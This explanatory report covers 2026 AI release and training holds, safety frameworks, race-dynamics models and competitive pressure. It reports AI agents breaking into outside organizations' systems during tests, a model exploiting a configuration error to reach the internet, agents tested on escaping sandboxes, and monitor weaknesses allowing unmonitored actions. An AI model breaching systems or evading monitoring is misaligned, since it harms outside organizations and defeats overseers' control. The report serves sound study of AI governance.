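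Most users gain from this arrangement if everyone would otherwise get the model later. Vetted defenders gain more, because they can look for flaws before attackers have equally strong tools. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 serious vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, and it is working with others to fix them. Such repairs also protect people who never use the model.

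Restricting access hurts defenders outside the programs. OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Daybreak requires identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, and individual members must also use hardware security keys. A large company can meet these conditions fairly easily, but they may discourage a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. Business customers of Fable and Mythos also lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their traffic for 30 days to detect attacks and reduce false alarms.

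Biology safeguards give the developer's own scientists an advantage over outside researchers. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, while Fable sent most outside biologists' questions to a weaker model. Anthropic has since opened a verification program that gives life scientists access to its models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards. For researchers who haven't joined such a program, the safeguards delay beneficial research along with dangerous research.

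Fable also blocks a narrow set of AI development tasks, including work on large-scale training systems and AI chip design. At launch it did so without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, but warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. Unlike a block on weapons questions, this restriction could directly slow the growth of AI capabilities by denying other developers help from one of the strongest models. The restriction may also widen Anthropic's lead, since its own researchers presumably don't face the same limit.

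The gap also makes AI progress harder for outsiders to judge. Someone who tests Fable on virology may be measuring the fallback model, and someone who tests the standard version of Astra on advanced hacking will mostly measure its refusals. Either tester could conclude that dangerous capabilities have stalled when the developers have only withheld them.

More precise classifiers would narrow the gap, and their quality can also determine whether a new model is released to the public. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.

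## Holding back training runs and releases

A developer can hold back a release, limit its own staff's use of a model or postpone the next training run until its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI did all three in 2026, partly because of their written safety policies and partly because their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests.

### How a safety framework works as a gate

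A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The developer tests each new model and, if the model reaches a threshold, must put the matching safeguards in place before going further. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes a threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025. If tests showed that a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, the company would tighten security before releasing the model. Under another threshold, a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would trigger a similar response.

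GPT-6 Astra shows how the steps work in practice. "Critical" is the top level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company first wrote in 2023. OpenAI says a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

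OpenAI then tested Astra against this definition. The model scored 100% on a public test, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and asked experts to assess the model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra was.

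The safeguards had to cover both misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. In tests of attempts to bypass restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI decided that these refusals and its other safeguards were enough to release Astra if it limited access to the most advanced cyber functions.

OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. If it had waited for proof, work on a Critical model would have continued under the old rules for most of August. Tightening controls on suspicion will sometimes delay a model that turns out to be below the threshold, but it avoids the lag that comes from waiting for proof.

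A developer also needs a margin of safety, because a model can keep improving between tests. If dangerous ability grows in step with general capability, the margin is roughly:

margin = growth rate × time between tests

With growth of 15 index points a year and a test every three months, the developer should act when a model is about 4 points below the threshold. If growth rises to 28.5 points a year, the developer needs a margin of about 7 points or has to test twice as often.

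The weakness of these frameworks is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges its own safeguards and can rewrite the policy.

### How the commitments changed

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised not to release a model that was too risky for the safeguards in place until the safeguards were good enough. It also promised to define each level before building a model at the level below, so it would define ASL-4 before building an ASL-3 model.

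This second promise did not last. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without defining ASL-4 as fully as it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in the original, which were meant to show when a model was approaching those thresholds. Without tests written in advance, a developer has to decide what counts as too dangerous when it already has a model it wants to sell.

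A larger change came with version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The old and new rules can be written as:

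2023: inadequate safeguards → pause

2026: inadequate safeguards and a significant lead → pause

Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the added condition may seldom be met. When Anthropic later held back, it therefore seems to have done so more by choice than by obligation.

OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its stated requirements. It announced on 18 August that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training" and that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. A framework that acts only at release cannot prevent harm from a model still in training or testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

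OpenAI now applies its main alignment methods at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. It is improving the reward models that detect unsafe behaviour and training models to be more honest about their actions and limits. The company has not published the standard of evidence that a training run must meet, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the new requirement is.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the holds of 2026

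On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had caused an intrusion Hugging Face detected about a week earlier. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations. Meta and Google later reported break-ins by their own models, also during cybersecurity tests.

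These incidents led directly to several of the holds below. The stated reasons are the developers' own.

| When in 2026 | What the developer held back | For how long | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos models | About four months | Misuse in cyberattacks | Use by a small group of cyber defenders |
| July to August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Security and alignment | Some research under new controls |
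| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start of hold not published | Security and alignment | Smaller training runs and tests |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: internal Astra work below the new security standard | Varied by task | Security | Work that met the standard |
| By 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Security | Lower-risk environments |
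| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security, after a model gained internet access | Attacks by its own agents to test its defences |
| From 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Alignment | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| November to January | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Smaller research projects |
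| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Misuse | Sale of existing models |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | Not published | Unfinished testing and monitoring | Limited internal use |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear case of a model being held back for alignment reasons alone. Most other holds were at least partly about misuse or security.

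The longest hold was on the release of a finished model. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending Anthropic against a critic, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but competitors did catch up. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Defenders with early access to Mythos therefore had about eight months to find and repair flaws before a comparable Chinese model appeared.

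Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* makes a similar claim. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos for much the same reason, so the claim holds only for development, not release. The difference matters for the growth of capabilities because a developer can still do research with a model it withholds from customers.

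OpenAI paused some development work for longer than other work. Right after the break-in, it stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided task by task what could resume. On 7 August, it added further controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted networks and stronger protection for the model's weights. A significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI had not moved them to systems that met the new standard. It moved safety and alignment work first, which gave that work a temporary advantage over capability research. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold even after the large run restarted on 28 August.

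The new controls did not prevent another incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. When training resumed on 1 October, the models no longer had internet access.

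Anthropic's pause followed problems in its own tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models reached real computer systems after an error left a partner's test environment connected to the internet, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the training pause lasted several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that ends a task if the model seems to be trying to escape.

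Some holds ended with lasting changes to how models train, which may matter more than the lost weeks. For instance, a model without internet access during training has to practise web research on stored or simulated pages, so it may learn less about how live websites behave unless the simulations are good enough to compensate.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described four separate measures:

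- Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that smaller-scale research continues.
- It paused the general release of some new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Amodei gave no end date.
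- It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It will experiment with a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei. During those two weeks, staff may not use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use.

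Some press reports confused the pre-training delay with the paused releases. Johnson opens with a six-week delay to a model's public release, but the six weeks apply only to pre-training. That model does not exist yet, so nobody can misuse it. The paused releases involve models that Anthropic has already built, and those pauses could last a week or a year. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* makes the same mistake in its headline but distinguishes the two measures in the article.

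The pause on releases is also narrower than it sounds. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, with improvements in coding, reasoning and image understanding. Either the pause began after that date or it does not cover every new version of an existing model. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and much of the work he described is ordinary computer security. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Claude is helping write the replacements, so more capable models may shorten future delays of this kind.

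A release hold can be expensive for a company that depends on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months and its successor arrives on schedule, delaying its release by six weeks removes almost a quarter of that period. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus states that the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive.

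### Effects on the capability trend

The holds had little visible effect on the best available models up to September 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch's estimate of the recent trend.

The holds may still have slowed growth. If they delayed Astra by four weeks, the 17-point gain would have taken a year without them, and growth would have been 17 points a year instead of 16. No one could reliably detect such a small difference from two models. Epoch's tables give OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another, so updating the index can change a score by almost as much as a two-week pause would.

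An upper limit on the loss is easier to calculate. OpenAI's two pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, total 25 days. If the company had made no progress on those days, it would have lost about 1 point at the usual rate. OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer, but has not said when it had planned to start it. If the run would otherwise have begun on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role in the break-in, the hold lasted 38 days, equivalent to about 1.6 points. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some days twice. Both figures leave out the slower pace of work under the new controls, which OpenAI says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

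METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, over a year that included several of these holds. According to the Associated Press, METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from the help of AI itself. But a short interruption may barely change a yearly average. If the company had stopped completely for one month out of 12, a true speed-up of about 2.1 times would appear as 1.9, a difference well within METR's margin of error. Most of the 12 months also came before the summer's incidents.

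Leading developers continued to release models in October and November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

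Google's releases point to a reason why the index may miss a hold even when it costs one company a good deal. The best available score depends on whichever developer is ahead:

best score = max(A, B)

Suppose developer A's best model scores 1 point higher than developer B's, and A stops for six weeks while B continues. A loses 1.7 points of progress, but the best score between them is only 1 point lower than it would have been, because B takes the lead. A hold by one company therefore slows the frontier by no more than that company's lead, unless its competitors depend on its research or decide to wait too.

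The effect of Anthropic's pre-training delay also cannot be seen in the models released in the autumn. The model that starts training in January must first go through pre-training, post-training and testing, so customers would notice the delay only later in 2027. Even then, Anthropic could make up some of the time with better algorithms developed during the wait.

The shift of staff and computing power may last longer than any of the holds. The Indian Express reports that safety work received only 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July, before the latest transfers. If the extra people and resources stay in safety work after January, they could slow capability growth for some time. However, security engineers who protect research systems may also prevent incidents that would cause new holds.

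### Checking a delay from outside

All these estimates depend on dates that the developers supplied themselves. The objection in Tech Trenches, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, applies to most of the holds in the table. The real length of a delay is:

delay = actual start − start without the safety requirement

Outsiders may eventually learn when a training run started, but they can only estimate when it would have started without safety measures. Large training runs can slip because chips arrive late or the software is not ready. If Anthropic's run would have been four weeks late anyway, its safety measures caused only two of the six weeks of delay. A company that is behind schedule could also describe an ordinary setback as caution and get credit for it.

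Anthropic's stock-market filing provides some independent support. The company made it public on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). NDTV reports that the filing disclosed a pre-training delay of more than a month. American law makes companies liable for serious misstatements in such filings, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to invent a delay.

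The filing and the essay may describe different delays. NDTV describes a pause of more than a month that had already happened by 26 October, while the essay describes a start that moved from November to January. The filing may have referred to the same delay while it was still a plan. If the delays were separate, they would total more than ten weeks, or about 3 index points. Press accounts of the two documents do not establish whether there was one delay or two.

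The reasons also differ. According to NDTV, the filing mentions theft of the weights and intellectual property, while the essay also mentions alignment. Alignment may have become a reason later, or lawyers may have thought that investors cared more about theft. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would host evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, it announced a delay that no competitor had matched.

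Anthropic first submitted its filing confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before making it public. The National Law Review compares such drafts to see what companies add or remove. If the delay appears in one draft but not in the one before, outsiders would know roughly when Anthropic decided to disclose it, but not when the company had really expected to be ready.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access like that of its employees, offer a more direct check. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator who could read internal plans and talk to engineers could find out whether the November date was realistic and whether the work done during the delay was really about safety.

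In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even when evaluators see the evidence, the public may not, as with Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment.

Evaluators may also be unable to confirm a fix even when they have access to a company's systems. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of unmonitored actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. If a hold is supposed to end when safeguards are good enough, the developer may be the only one who knows whether they are.

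Developers could make future delays easier to check by telling evaluators, before each run, when they plan to start and what conditions must be met first. An evaluator could then report whether the developer had waited, and why, without publishing details of the model. For the run that Anthropic postponed to January, evaluators can still compare the company's internal plans with what it does, but they can no longer record the original schedule in advance.

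## Competition between developers

A developer that holds back alone may lose customers and its lead to a rival that continues. If every developer held back for the same six weeks, none would fall behind the others. Developers may therefore accept a shared delay that none of them will accept alone.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to delay a training run for safety work. Each delay costs the developer that waits 1, but makes a shared disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to each of them. If only one waits, its competitor also takes business worth 2 from it.

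| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | Both get 3 | A gets −1, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

A and B each do better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 0. If neither had continued, each would have got 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic gave a related reason when it dropped its pledge to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the company as arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

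### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

Safety therefore slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

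The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose:

s = µ / (en)

When µ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

Suppose two teams compete with µ at 1.5 and e at 1. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, there is never a disaster, and the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.67 percentage points (0.01/1.5). But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by 0.5 percentage points. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut safety.

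The two teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.75, where each would lose as much as it gained from a further cut. The chance of disaster is now 25%, and each team's expected payoff is only 0.375. Competition has made both teams faster, but neither is more likely to win because both scores rose by 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. In the table, x is a team's own capability, Δ is the most capable team's lead over the second, and k is en − e + 1. Safety never exceeds 1.

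| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, large µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) | 0 |
| Their own capability | x / k | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)k) | k^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) |

"Small" means below en in the first row, below k in the second and below e in the third.

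When every team's capability is public, the leader gives up just enough safety to make it pointless for the others to try to catch up. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the second team could then catch up only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader doesn't have to give up any safety.

These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 1.5:

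| Teams | Enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

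The paper's most surprising result is that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about capabilities. Later work qualifies this. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, because rivals may learn either that they are far apart or that they are close. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), openness lowers the risk except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

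Secrecy can also undermine an agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This may be why a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in To Vima, combined a proposal for a possible global slowdown with a way to verify that competitors comply.

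Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring research approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Favouring such approaches would change the direction of AI development as well as its speed.

### Putting the safety tax into the model

In the 2013 model, every unit of safety costs one unit of speed. Jensen and colleagues let the cost vary. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

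performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^−θ

X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β set how quickly returns diminish. Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90% chance. θ is the safety tax. If θ is 1 and a developer doubles performance without putting more compute into safety, the odds fall from 9 to 4.5, or an 82% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0, extra performance doesn't reduce safety. A negative θ is an alignment bonus, meaning that extra performance increases safety. The paper's example of a small or non-existent tax is the self-driving car, because few people will buy one that isn't both capable and safe.

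The size of the tax determines whether more compute makes a race safer. If developers use c times as much compute for both purposes, the odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, four times the compute raises the odds by 41% when θ is 0.5 and lowers them by 29% when θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute therefore makes identical developers less safe if θ exceeds α/β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, and the experiments on alignment training suggest it varies with the method.

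*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms favour speed more when the same total resources are split among more of them, and above a critical market size they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### When cheaper safety lowers total risk

A breakthrough in alignment could leave AI as dangerous as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates this with a model by Trager and four co-authors. When a safety method makes each level of performance less risky, developers may use it to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk. This is called risk compensation. In a simplified form:

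total risk = risk per unit of performance × performance

If a new method halves the risk per unit of performance and developers respond by doubling performance, total risk stays the same and capability grows faster. If they can raise performance by only 20%, total risk falls by 40%. Such a method therefore helps most when developers are already close to the highest performance they can reach. Reckless developers tend to be near that limit, so a small safety improvement may do more good among them than among cautious ones, who still have room to take more risk.

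OpenAI assured customers that they could delegate work to GPT-6 Astra with more confidence. That assurance might lead them to give the model longer tasks and check its work less, in which case they would use it more but lose some of the gain in safety.

In some models, safer technology raises total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes two states racing for a military advantage. Each can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can wait, and they deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version.

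A safety improvement that cuts this risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes both states reckless. With the draft's other settings, it raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to 17%. Further improvements lower that chance, because neither state has a riskier version to switch to. But even if the risk per deployment fell to 8%, the overall risk would be about 9%, still higher than the original 4%.

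This example depends on rivals who were holding back because of the danger. Very hostile rivals hold back less, so safety improvements start to help sooner. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. Partial compensation is more plausible and would turn some alignment progress into faster capabilities growth.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal. A state far behind gives up, but a hostile state only slightly behind may cut corners because it has no other way to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment that supports part of this. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Players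 in a game don't face the lawsuits, regulators and worried employees that a company does, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in a real AI lab.

### How long leads last

The 2013 model describes a race with one finish line, but AI companies compete in a long series of releases. According to Yeni Şafak, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. In a review of Anthropic's stock-market filing, thezvi judged that the company had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, then had the best product again with Claude Opus 5.5. That model came out on 22 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

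When leads are short, a six-week delay can be enough to lose first place, but the next release may win it back. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, so a race should be safer when a small lead does not decide the outcome. A small lead could become decisive if AI begins to improve itself fast enough for the lead to grow. thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this has a strong reason to avoid even a short delay.

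Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed models by about four months, or 5 points on an index that rises 15 points a year. The lag is longer when measured from the date a closed model first exists rather than from its release. China's GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting security flaws eight months after Anthropic first had the model and four months after its general release.

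No developer has clearly slowed down because a rival did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November, when Anthropic had originally planned to start its next pre-training run. These dates are weak evidence about the speed of training, because the released models had largely been built before the rival's hold began. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both had parts of their reinforcement learning on pause. But each company had discovered that its own models had broken into outside systems, which explains the overlap better than imitation does.

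On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI asked every frontier developer to commit not to build superintelligence if that would mean losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's post contained no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

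### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October describes the same dilemma from a developer's side, since a company that pauses alone can lose ground to competitors and still be exposed to the risk. The filing warns that safety measures could slow the company's gains relative to competitors "that do not adopt similar constraints", as Yeni Şafak quotes it. Pauses in training could also delay revenue and leave the company behind, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also reports a warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, which would leave dangers that Anthropic cannot remove by itself.

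Prospectuses list almost anything that could hurt investors, so these warnings don't show how large Anthropic expects the loss to be. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic called the returns on safety investment unclear in an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, but said it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy systems.

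Long contracts for computing power add to the pressure. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. If the payments were even, six weeks would cost about $5 to $7 billion. During a training delay, Anthropic could still use the computers to serve customers and run experiments. But a developer with bills this large needs new models to keep bringing in revenue.

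### The race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also reward safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", responsible practices spread because other companies copy published methods and compete for the same recruits and customers. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He adds that a "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

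A small change to the 2013 model shows what such rewards would have to achieve. Let w be the value of the recruits and customers that complete safety would bring, as a fraction of the value of winning, and let a team receive that value in proportion to its safety level. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium becomes:

s = µ(1/n + w) / e

In the two-team example, a reward of 0.1 raises safety from 0.75 to 0.9 and cuts the chance of disaster from 25% to 10%. A reward of one-sixth would be enough for complete safety. Rewards smaller than the prize can therefore change behaviour, but recruits and customers can only reward practices they can see.

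The spread of embedded evaluators is the best recent example of a race to the top. Anthropic committed to hosting them, OpenAI followed, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, called for similar steps. But hosting evaluators burdens a developer much less than delaying its next model, and no competitor had matched Anthropic's six-week delay when it was announced. The race to the top may work well only for practices that don't make a developer lose its lead.

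Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and points to occasions when it gave up revenue or much of its lead. thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and draws competitors into both. He considers this a poor bargain because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. The evidence from recruits may also be less reliable than it seems, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices.

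The models support helping a careful developer to lead only under some conditions. Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy for one developer's compute can make the race more dangerous. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the leader can spend freely on safety. Helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually lowers the risk, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often raises it. The case for Anthropic's leadership therefore depends partly on how much more careful it is than OpenAI or Google, and on whether its lead is large enough to let it slow down. Leads are only a few months long, which suggests that Anthropic could not slow down without losing its lead.

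### Users who move to less restricted models

Customers can avoid a restriction by taking their work elsewhere. Yeni Şafak reports that open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Customers had apparently moved much of their cheaper work to open models but kept paying Anthropic for work they valued more.

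Price could account for much of that shift. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The Vercel figures do not show how many customers left because of refusals or other safeguards. There is some direct evidence that safeguards matter. A company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, and thezvi lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter. Neither account measures how much work moved.

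The effect of a restriction depends on how much of the blocked work moves and how well another model can do it:

share of the effect that remains = 1 − m × r

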